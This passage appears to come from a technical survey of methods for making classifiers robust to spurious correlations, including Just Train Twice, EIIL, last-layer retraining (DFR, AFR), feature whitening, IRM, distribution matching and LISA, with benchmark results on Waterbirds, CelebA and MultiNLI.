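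The derivation assumes that every example has the same core strength and a correct label, and neither is true of real data. Mislabelled examples also have a high loss early in training. Nam and colleagues support their method by comparing their result with earlier work showing that networks fit randomly labelled examples late, but this similarity also means that the method can confuse mislabelled examples with minority ones. If 2 per cent of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 70 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", more than the 56 real waterbirds on land. Both kinds would end up in the error set, and the extra weight would teach the second network to call landbirds waterbirds. Group labels would not fix this, because the wrong label and the land background would also put those 70 images in the group "waterbird on land".

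Hard examples cause problems for Just Train Twice even when their labels are correct, because the method upweights every training example that its first model misclassifies. On MultiNLI, the worst group under ERM was neutral sentence pairs with a negation word. The error set contained 67.1 per cent of this group, but the group made up only 2.2 per cent of the error set, compared with 1.0 per cent of the training data. Most of the other errors were probably difficult sentence pairs. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 67.9 per cent to 72.6 per cent, but lowered average accuracy from 82.4 to 78.6 per cent. Group DRO, which used the true groups, was five points more accurate than Just Train Twice on the worst group and only one point less accurate than ERM on average.

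Finally, the shortcut may be too weak to dominate early training. Nam and colleagues showed this on Colored MNIST by making colour the target and the digit the nuisance attribute. Colour is easier to learn than digit shape. The network was 99.97 per cent accurate on data without the correlation, and its losses on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images were almost indistinguishable throughout training.

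The weak shortcut did no harm in that experiment, but a correlation can do harm without dominating early training. In the Gaussian model described earlier, the classifier with the best average performance gives some weight to the nuisance feature whenever that feature is at all predictive of the label. The rare groups then have a somewhat higher loss than the others, which is hard to distinguish from the higher loss of examples that are simply difficult.

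Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, measured how well EIIL separates the groups on several datasets. For each class, they compared the rare group's share in the two environments that EIIL inferred. On datasets with a strong spurious correlation, the shares differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points. The difference was only 0.8 points in the smaller class of CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two of the MultiNLI classes, so training on those environments is close to training on a random split.

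### Why inputs and labels are not enough

Even a better algorithm would need an assumption of this kind. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone do not determine which features are spurious. Their example has two features, the shape of a digit and its colour, and pools data from two environments of equal size. The table shows two ways the data could have arisen.

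| | If shape is the stable feature | If colour is the stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| Colour agrees with the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |

In both cases, shape agrees with the label in 75 per cent of the pooled data and colour in 85 per cent. The two features are also independent given the label, so both agree with it in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75 per cent of examples, and every other combination is equally common in the two cases. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must therefore treat the two cases alike, even though it should rely on a different feature in each. Lin and colleagues extend this to any data of this general type by showing that a different choice of stable features could have produced the same distribution.

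They then trained existing methods on images from both cases and tested them on data where the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time. They gave the true environments to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises features whose relation to the label changes between environments. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
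|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL did as well as IRM when shape was the stable feature, because its reference model relied on colour, which was spurious. When colour was the stable feature, EIIL discarded it. Its success on the usual benchmark therefore depends on the assumption that the reference model relies on the spurious feature, which is true there. In practice, people often know which feature should count, such as the bird rather than the background in a bird classifier, but they know this from the task, not from the images and labels.

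Lin and colleagues propose inferring the environments from additional information that comes with each example, such as the time or place of recording. This takes less work than labelling an attribute, but it helps only if the spurious relation varies with that information. Ghaznavi and colleagues argue that their method, described below, is consistent with the theorem because it only makes a trained model less dependent on the shortcuts it has learned, without trying to identify spurious attributes. This helps only if the features the model relies on really are shortcuts.

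### When inferred groups are good enough

Even a reference model that relies entirely on spurious features may not give useful groups. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, study methods that infer groups and then look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every group. They derive two conditions that the groups must meet, and the approach fails if either is violated.

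The condition that Chen and colleagues call falsity exposure requires every spurious feature that predicts the label to do so differently in different groups. Suppose that the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of photographs, that a watermark matches the bird in 80 per cent, and that, for each kind of bird, the watermark is independent of the background. EIIL splits the data by the stronger correlation, so the background matches the bird in one set and conflicts with it in the other. The watermark still matches the bird in 80 per cent of each set. A method that looks for stable features will therefore keep the watermark, and Chen and colleagues prove that the best classifier under that method's objective relies on the watermark.

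The other condition, label balance, requires every group to have the same class proportions. On MultiNLI, the measured ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other. For a sentence pair whose meaning fits both labels equally well, the odds of the first label are then 2.87 to 1 in one group and 0.17 to 1 in the other. The relation between the core features and the label therefore differs between the groups, so the invariance penalty discourages the model from using those features.

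Colored MNIST, the standard test for these methods, meets both conditions because it has a single two-valued spurious feature and equally common classes, so it is a poor guide to how the methods will perform on other data. Chen and colleagues instead suggest sorting examples into bands by the reference model's prediction, so that within each band the prediction carries no information about the label, and then reweighting the labels to equal proportions. They prove that this is sufficient if the reference model captures the spurious features perfectly, which is again an assumption about what the model has learned.

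### Choosing a model

Hyperparameters and stopping point affect the result at least as much as the method does. Liu and colleagues tuned three methods on validation data, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. The table shows the resulting worst-group test accuracies, in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
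|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |

ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 47.2 per cent on CelebA when tuned for that metric. All three methods did worse than this when tuned for average accuracy. Tuning for average accuracy typically favoured weaker L2 penalties and longer training, conditions under which reweighting loses its effect.

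A small number of group labels can be enough to tune a method, though someone still has to know which attribute to label. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, it scored 86.9 per cent. With half as many images, it scored 76.0 per cent.

Yang and colleagues looked for a selection rule that needs no attribute labels. They trained many methods on each dataset, applied different rules for when to stop training, and compared each rule with an oracle that picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy were lost relative to the oracle, next to the class entropies given earlier (1 means balanced classes).

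| Dataset | Class entropy | Loss when selecting by overall accuracy | Loss when selecting by worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes | 0.45 | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CheXpert | 0.47 | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | 0.67 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.97 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift | 0.99 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Average | | 15.0 | 1.8 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, so it needs only class labels. Selecting by balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, lost 2.7 points, and selecting by AUC lost 8.4.

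In the table, selecting by overall accuracy does most harm where the classes are unequal, which suggests why worst-class accuracy works so well. In CheXpert, an entropy of 0.47 means that the smaller class makes up about 10 per cent of the data. A model that always predicts the larger class is right about 90 per cent of the time but has zero accuracy on every group in the smaller class. A model close to this one can be selected on overall accuracy, but not on worst-class accuracy. Race and gender are almost unrelated to the label in CheXpert, so the groups within a class probably have fairly similar accuracies, and averaging them loses little.

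Class accuracy averages over the groups in a class, weighted by their size, so it can stay high even when the model is much less accurate on a small group. Blond men are about 6 per cent of the blond people in CelebA's training set. If the validation set has a similar mix, accuracy on blond men could fall from 80 per cent to zero while accuracy on all blond people fell by less than five points. Selecting by worst-class accuracy also lost the most on CelebA.

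Selecting by worst-class accuracy can fail completely when the classes are balanced and the correlation is strong. In the Gaussian model at a 95/5 mix, the classifier with the best average accuracy is 21 points less accurate on bias-conflicting examples than one that ignores the nuisance feature. If the mix is the same in both classes, the first classifier is still more accurate on each class, so the rule selects it. None of the six datasets tests this case properly. MetaShift has balanced classes, but its correlation is mild, and even selecting by overall accuracy lost only 1.9 points there.

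The mix of groups in the validation data also affects how much a failure on one group lowers the accuracy of its class. Half the waterbirds in the standard Waterbirds validation set are on land, so a fall in accuracy from 60 per cent to zero on those images would lower accuracy on all waterbirds by 30 points. If the validation data had the same mix as the training set, the drop would be only three points. Validation data set aside from the training data will usually have that mix.

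A good selection rule doesn't guarantee that a method will help. When Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-class accuracy and used no attribute labels, Just Train Twice did about as well as ERM on average across their twelve datasets.

### Newer methods

Ghaznavi and colleagues (2024) use no group labels for either training or model selection. Their method, EVaLS, refits only the final layer of a trained network, using equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class of held-out data. To choose the settings, they run EIIL on other held-out data, split the two environments it infers by class, and select for the highest accuracy on the worst of the resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy was 88.4 per cent on Waterbirds and 85.3 per cent on CelebA. Selecting with true group labels gave 89.4 and 84.6 per cent, so the inferred environments were about as useful as the labels.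 Part of the Waterbirds result may come from the even mix of backgrounds in the standard validation set. They do not apply the full method to CivilComments and MultiNLI, where EIIL barely separates the groups.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026) address the problem of hard examples by first training a deliberately biased network for a tenth of the usual time. They train a second network with the first's log-probabilities added to its scores, which pushes it to learn what the first missed. An example's average loss in the first network measures how poorly the shortcut fits it, and its average loss in the second measures how hard its core features are to learn. They keep the examples that the shortcut fits poorly, fill the remaining places with bias-aligned examples chosen by core difficulty, and train an ordinary network on the result. On Waterbirds, training on 10 per cent of the data gave a worst-group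 accuracy of 91.9 per cent, against 81.2 per cent for class-balanced ERM on all of it.

The paper uses no group labels for validation because it copies common hyperparameter settings for the network from earlier studies instead of tuning them. Many of those studies tuned with group labels, so the settings may indirectly reflect group information. The user also has to choose how much data to keep. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.9 per cent with 10 per cent of the data and 83.5 per cent with 60 per cent of it, while on MetaShift the best fraction was 40 per cent. Without group labels, a user has no direct way to find the right fraction for a new dataset.

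*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers environments from the network while it trains, so it needs no separate reference model. It measures how much closer each example lies to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, and splits the data at the median. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images are bias-conflicting, so they would make up only 10 per cent of the lower half even if the ordering were perfect. ProME needs no group labels for training examples, but it uses group-labelled validation data to fit the final classifier, set its regularisation and choose among saved versions of the network. Its average worst-group accuracy is 87.0 per cent, against 83.9 for the best earlier method with the same access to labels, but this result doesn't show how well ProME would do without any group labels.

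Published tables are not always reliable about whether a result used group labels for validation. Ghaznavi and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 77.2 per cent for EIIL on Waterbirds and mark it as using group labels for validation, while Fazla and Hashemi list the same figure but mark it as not using them.

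## Retraining only the last layer

Some of the methods above, such as EVaLS, train a network in the ordinary way and then fit only its final layer again. The layers before the last turn an input x into a list of numbers, its features h(x). In a classifier with two classes, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results and a constant:

$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

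A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer. If some of them represent the bird and others the background, the network may misclassify birds only because the last layer gives the background too much weight. In that case, choosing new weights for that layer would be enough to fix these errors.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). On Waterbirds it has five steps:

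1. Train a ResNet-50 by ERM on the whole training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the others and compute the features of the validation images.
3. Keep every validation image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group, which gives about 500 images.
4. Scale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss, sets many weights to exactly zero.
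5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

The only setting to tune in the refit is the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because there are about four times as many features as images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7 per cent instead of 92.9. Averaging several fits also helps. On CelebA, the average of three fits reached 88.6 per cent, compared with 85 for a single fit.

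DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA. These results are close to those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell by about four points on both datasets. Worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer depends little on how well the original network did. One network improved from 24.1 to 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds.

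Retraining more of the network did not help. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last block of layers on CelebA's balanced images, worst-group accuracy was 83.0 per cent, five points lower than with the last layer alone. Training every layer from scratch on the 500 balanced images from Waterbirds gave only 35.6 per cent, because that is too few images to learn features from.

### What new weights can and cannot correct

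A small model shows why balanced data remove the weight on the background. Let the label y and the attribute a each be 1 or −1, and let c be a core feature whose distribution depends only on the label. A logistic regression gives them weights $w_c$ and $w_a$. Leaving out the constant, the slope of its expected loss at $w_a = 0$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_a} = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{y\,a}{1+e^{\,w_c\,y\,c}}\right]$$

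At a 95/5 mix, y and a usually agree, so the slope is negative and training increases the weight on the attribute. If the four groups are the same size, the attribute is 1 as often as −1 within each class, so the positive and negative terms cancel and the slope is zero. Since the loss is convex, zero is then the best weight for the attribute, and using the background no longer reduces the loss.

Retraining the last layer cannot separate inputs that have the same features. If a network had features only for the background, waterbirds on land and landbirds on land would have the same features, and any last layer would give them the same predictions. The layer's accuracies on the two groups would add up to 100 per cent, so worst-group accuracy could not exceed 50 per cent.

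An experiment on ImageNet shows a milder form of this limit. Image networks tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4 per cent of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 per cent by refitting the last layer on a version of ImageNet without the usual textures. A network trained on those images from the start reached 81.4 per cent.

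### Evidence that ordinary training learns core features

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks by ERM on several versions of Waterbirds to measure what the networks learn about the birds themselves. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
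|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained only on birds on grey. A network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird and the background therefore contribute almost independently, so it is easy to reduce one contribution by changing the last layer.

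Waterbirds is weak evidence about what ERM learns from biased data, though, because these networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Fitting a last layer to the pretrained features, with no other training on Waterbirds, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7 per cent. Without pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9 per cent, barely above the limit for a network that has features only for the background. The 4,795 training images are probably too few to learn what birds look like. CelebA is stronger evidence. A network trained on it from scratch had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8 per cent, which DFR raised to 85.0, so ERM must have learned features for hair colour from the biased data.

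Kirichenko and colleagues also tested much stronger correlations on a five-class version of Colored MNIST, using networks that had not been pretrained. A network trained on data without any spurious correlation reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.5 per cent.

| Share of training images in which colour matches class | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
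| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

DFR recovers most of the lost accuracy even where ERM fails completely, but it recovers less as the correlation gets stronger. The features for digit shape therefore seem to get worse as colour becomes a better predictor.

Some of this success may come from features that are useful for almost any image. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, in which the top half shows a 0 or a 1 and the bottom half determines the label. In the version with a 7 or a 9 in the bottom half, a network trained on images whose top digit always matched the label had a worst-group accuracy of zero, but refitting its last layer raised this to 99 per cent. A network trained only on the top halves reached 92.5 per cent after the same refit, although it had not seen a 7 or a 9 before then. In the version with photographs of cars and trucks,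 the network trained only on top halves reached 61.4 per cent, and the one trained on whole images did about as well, so there is no sign that the latter had learned to tell cars from trucks. When the top digit matched the label in 99 or 95 per cent of the training images, refitting came close to the best possible accuracy in every version.

The networks of Shah and colleagues ignored the photographs when the correlation was perfect, so the two sets of results agree. In these experiments, a few exceptions to the correlation in the training data were enough to make a network learn the core feature. No theory yet explains why, and Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe the idea that networks learn the core feature as a key assumption without substantial theoretical justification.

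### Balancing features and classifier separately

These experiments all involve a spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues tested whether the last layer is also the main problem in the other kinds of shift. They divided each network into its features and its classifier, and trained each part on the unmodified data, with balanced sampling, or with a reweighted loss. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets in which each kind of shift dominates.

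| Kind of shift | Balancing the features | Balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The gains are large in the settings where one would expect misplaced weights. Under class imbalance, changing the constant b can correct much of the error. Neither kind of balancing helps with unseen attribute values, because there are no examples of them to upweight.

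Yang and colleagues conclude from the third row that ERM's features are not good enough under attribute imbalance. The evidence for this is thin, because a gain of 1.1 points is small compared with the variation between training runs on some of these datasets. On MultiNLI, which they class as attribute imbalance, ERM's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs.

The zero for the classifier may also have a simpler explanation. Unless they specify otherwise, Yang and colleagues report results without attribute labels, a setting in which they balance classes instead of groups. If they did so here, balancing could have had little effect on MultiNLI or MIMIC-CXR, the two datasets with attribute imbalance alone, because their classes are already almost equal in size. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on group-balanced data from MultiNLI, worst-group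 accuracy rose from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent. So ERM's features on that dataset support much better results than the zero suggests.

### Held-out data or balanced data

DFR refits the last layer on data that are group-balanced and new to the network. Researchers have disagreed about which of these two properties matters more. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the groups balanced and varied whether the network had already been trained on the images or texts. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent. For the last column, they trained the features without the minority groups, then included those groups in the refit.

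| Dataset | ERM | Refit on held-out data | Refit on training data | Refit on training data, minority groups new to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

Held-out data gave better results on every dataset. On CelebA, the advantage was 7.6 points even though the validation set has only 182 blond men, compared with 1,387 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation is that a network produces different features for rare examples it has trained on than for new examples from the same group, so weights fitted to the training examples work less well on new ones. The last column supports this explanation on every dataset except Waterbirds, because accuracy rose when the minority examples were new to the network.

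New data might help even without group balancing. In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar held back part of the training set and refitted the last layer on it. This improved worst-group accuracy without group labels, although in some cases a significant part of the gain came from class balancing alone. The later version, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, still uses group labels to select the model.

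It was unclear why refitting on data with the same imbalance should help. Hill and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, first suspected neural collapse, a tendency late in training for the features of all training examples in a class to shrink towards a single point. Majority groups would largely determine where that point lies, which would bias the classifier. Held-out examples don't collapse this way, so refitting on them might find a less biased max-margin boundary. The measurements did not support this explanation. The features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and the refitted classifier was still far from the max-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

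Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the minority groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the refit. They compared each refitted network with one trained by ERM on all the data from both stages. Refitting helped substantially only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Its worst-group accuracy was similar to that of ERM trained at the same balance. With the four datasets' natural mix of groups and no class balancing, refitting never clearly improved on ERM.

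The earlier gains then have more ordinary causes. On Waterbirds, the refit used half of the standard validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original network was trained with class-balanced oversampling, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse late in training. Refitting on class-balanced held-out data repaired that damage, bringing networks trained with poor class balancing up to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM, because a linear fit on fixed features does not collapse in the same way.

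The two sets of experiments are compatible. Hill and colleagues show that new data help little unless they are better balanced, and Kirichenko and colleagues show that balanced data work better if they were not already used to train the network. However, exactly equal groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

### Refitting with fewer group labels

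Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, refits the last layer on held-out data without group labels. It gives more weight to examples on which the original network does badly. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of example i, and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in its class, the weight is proportional to

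$$\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

At γ = 0, the method only balances the classes. At γ = 4, an image with a probability of 0.10 gets 30 times the weight of one from the same class with a probability of 0.95. Hill and colleagues attribute AFR's success to this indirect group balancing. They expect DFR to be roughly the upper limit for refitting methods without group labels.

Like Just Train Twice, AFR also gives more weight to mislabelled and difficult examples. It takes less compute to tune, because trying another value of γ means refitting one layer instead of training a second network. Choosing γ still requires some group labels in the validation data.

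### Whitening the features

Recent work changes the features' scale instead of the mix of examples. The last layer is a linear model, so a preference for small weights should make it favour large-scale shortcuts, as in Puli and colleagues' example. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, express the preference in terms of variance. They divide the features into uncorrelated directions and write $\lambda_k$ for the variance along direction k. If $v_k$ is the change in the score for a move of one standard deviation in that direction, the squared size of the weights is

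$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Suppose the background varies with a variance of 25 and the bird with a variance of 1. To have the same effect on the score, the background needs a weight only one-fifth as large, so the penalty on its squared weight is 25 times smaller. A classifier trained to keep its weights small will therefore rely more on the background.

Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Scaling each feature separately, as DFR does, isn't enough, because if hundreds of features respond to the background, they vary together and their common direction still has a large variance. On whitened data, the max-margin classifier also minimises the average squared margin, subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example. It therefore avoids needlessly large margins, much like the loss functions that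 Puli and colleagues proposed.

Holstege and colleagues fitted class-balanced logistic regressions to the features of networks trained by ERM. On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over leaving them unprocessed and by 23.6 points over scaling each one separately. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. They used no group labels, even to choose the L2 penalty. A balanced validation set cannot explain the gain on Waterbirds either, because theirs had about the same mix as the training set, with only 13 waterbirds on land among 1,199 images.

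Whitening corrects for the scale of the attribute, but not for the information it carries about the label. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that the whitened classifier approaches in a model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. Measured before the spurious feature is scaled up, the ratio of its weight to the core feature's weight is

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}$$

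Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in both features, and ρ is twice the fraction of bias-aligned examples minus 1. With 90 per cent bias-aligned examples, ρ is 0.8. If σ is 0.1, the ratio is 0.02, so the classifier almost ignores the attribute. If σ is 1, the ratio is 0.59. As in the Gaussian model described earlier, the attribute provides useful information when the core feature is noisy.

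The method also assumes that high-variance directions tend to be spurious. On MultiNLI, the whitened classifier relied on directions with lower variance but did no better on the worst group. Negation words may not produce a high-variance direction in that dataset, and they can also affect whether one sentence follows from another.

Adding whitening to DFR and AFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The Waterbirds validation set may partly explain DFR's gain. Its smallest group has 13 images, so a balanced subset has only 52 images for fitting 2,048 weights, and the result depends heavily on which directions the penalty favours.

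## Invariance methods and the causal structure of the data

Balancing and last-layer retraining change how much each example or feature counts. Invariance methods instead make a model's predictions, or the features it uses to make them, vary less with the attribute. Most add a penalty to the training loss, but one popular method mixes pairs of training examples. Invariance methods usually need the attribute of every training example, or at least its source.

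### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The training data come from several environments e, such as hospitals or countries. IRM looks for features Φ on which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e$$

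Here $R^e$ is the risk in environment e. Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues train with a simpler version. It fixes w at the number 1 and penalises the slope of the risk there:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

If scaling the model's scores up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that environment's loss with respect to the scale is not zero, and the training objective adds a penalty.

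The colored digits that Lin and colleagues later used show how this works. Shape agrees with the label for 75 per cent of the examples in both training environments, while colour agrees for 80 per cent in the first and 90 per cent in the second. A classifier that uses one feature gives the class indicated by that feature a score of s, which corresponds to a probability $\hat p$. If the feature agrees with the label for a fraction p of the examples in an environment, the slope is $s(\hat p - p)$, which is zero when the model's confidence equals the feature's reliability. A classifier based on shape can be 75 per cent confident and incur no penalty in either environment. A classifier based on colour settles at 85 per cent, which is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second, so it incurs a penalty in both.

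The resulting penalty is about 0.015 before multiplication by λ, and the colour classifier's total loss is 0.28 lower than the shape classifier's. The shape classifier therefore has the lower loss once the penalty is included only if λ is above about 19. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, colour agreed with the label in only 10 per cent of the test images. On these images, ERM's accuracy was 17.1 per cent and IRM's was 66.9 per cent, close to the 73.0 per cent of a network trained on grey images.

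The theory behind IRM is much narrower than this result suggests. The proof that invariance in the training environments carries over to new ones covers only linear models, and it requires more environments as the number of features grows. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a nonlinear version. The environments also have to differ in the right way. Two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which correlations are unstable.

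Defining the environments by the attribute itself creates a different problem. In the Waterbirds training set, 85 per cent of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6 per cent on land. This difference violates the label balance condition of Chen and colleagues, so IRM would discourage the model from using the core features. Balancing the classes within each environment would remove the problem.

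### Matching distributions

Distribution matching penalises differences in the features or predictions themselves, whatever their relation to the label. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions through a function k that measures how similar two points are:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)]$$

The points u and u′ come from P, and v and v′ come from Q. If points from the same distribution resemble each other more than points from different ones, the result is positive. With a suitable k, such as a Gaussian function of distance, the result is zero only if P and Q are identical.

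CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares only covariances, which describe how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. *Deep CORAL* (2016) introduced the version for neural networks, and *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) writes its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

where $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of d features in two domains and the norm adds up the squared differences between their entries. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method may miss structure beyond these second-order statistics. The loss as written also ignores averages, so it would not detect a background that adds the same amount to a feature in every image.

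MMD began as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, and CORAL as a method for adapting a model to a new domain. As training penalties, both can do harm when the attribute is correlated with the label. Suppose a penalty forces a model to predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds of the Waterbirds training set. Waterbirds make up 85 per cent of the images with water backgrounds and 1.6 per cent of those with land backgrounds, so the error rates on the two backgrounds must add up to at least 83.6 per cent, however good the features are. Arjovsky and colleagues point out more generally that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong invariance when the core features or labels vary between environments. Matching within each class avoids this problem, but Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source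 Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, warn that it can also fail under spurious correlations.

### Mixing examples from different groups

LISA, from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, adds no penalty. It builds on mixup, a technique that trains a network on weighted averages of two examples and their labels:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

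The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the network minimises its ordinary average loss on the mixed examples. Mixup pairs examples at random, while LISA uses two kinds of pair. In the first kind, the examples share a label but have different attributes, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. The mixed image is still labelled "waterbird" but has a blended background. In the second kind, the examples share an attribute but have different labels, such as a landbird and a waterbird on land. The label then changes with λ while the background stays the same, so the background cannot predict the label. LISA picks one kind at random for each batch. Yao and colleagues chose each kind half the time on image datasets, but used only same-label pairs on CivilComments, which has eight attributes.

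This pairing also balances the data. Every waterbird on water is paired with one of the 56 waterbirds on land, so if λ averages one half, both backgrounds contribute equally to the class. This is probably partly why LISA works better than random mixing. Yao and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, in per cent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
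| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 66.3 |
| CORAL | 69.5 | 79.8 | 76.9 | 65.6 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

IRM and CORAL beat simple upweighting only on Colored MNIST. The ranking of LISA and group DRO is less stable than it appears in the table. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, LISA beat group DRO by ten points on Waterbirds (88.7 against 78.6) but trailed it on CelebA (86.3 against 89.0). The table shows the opposite order on both datasets.

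### Which independence an invariant model satisfies

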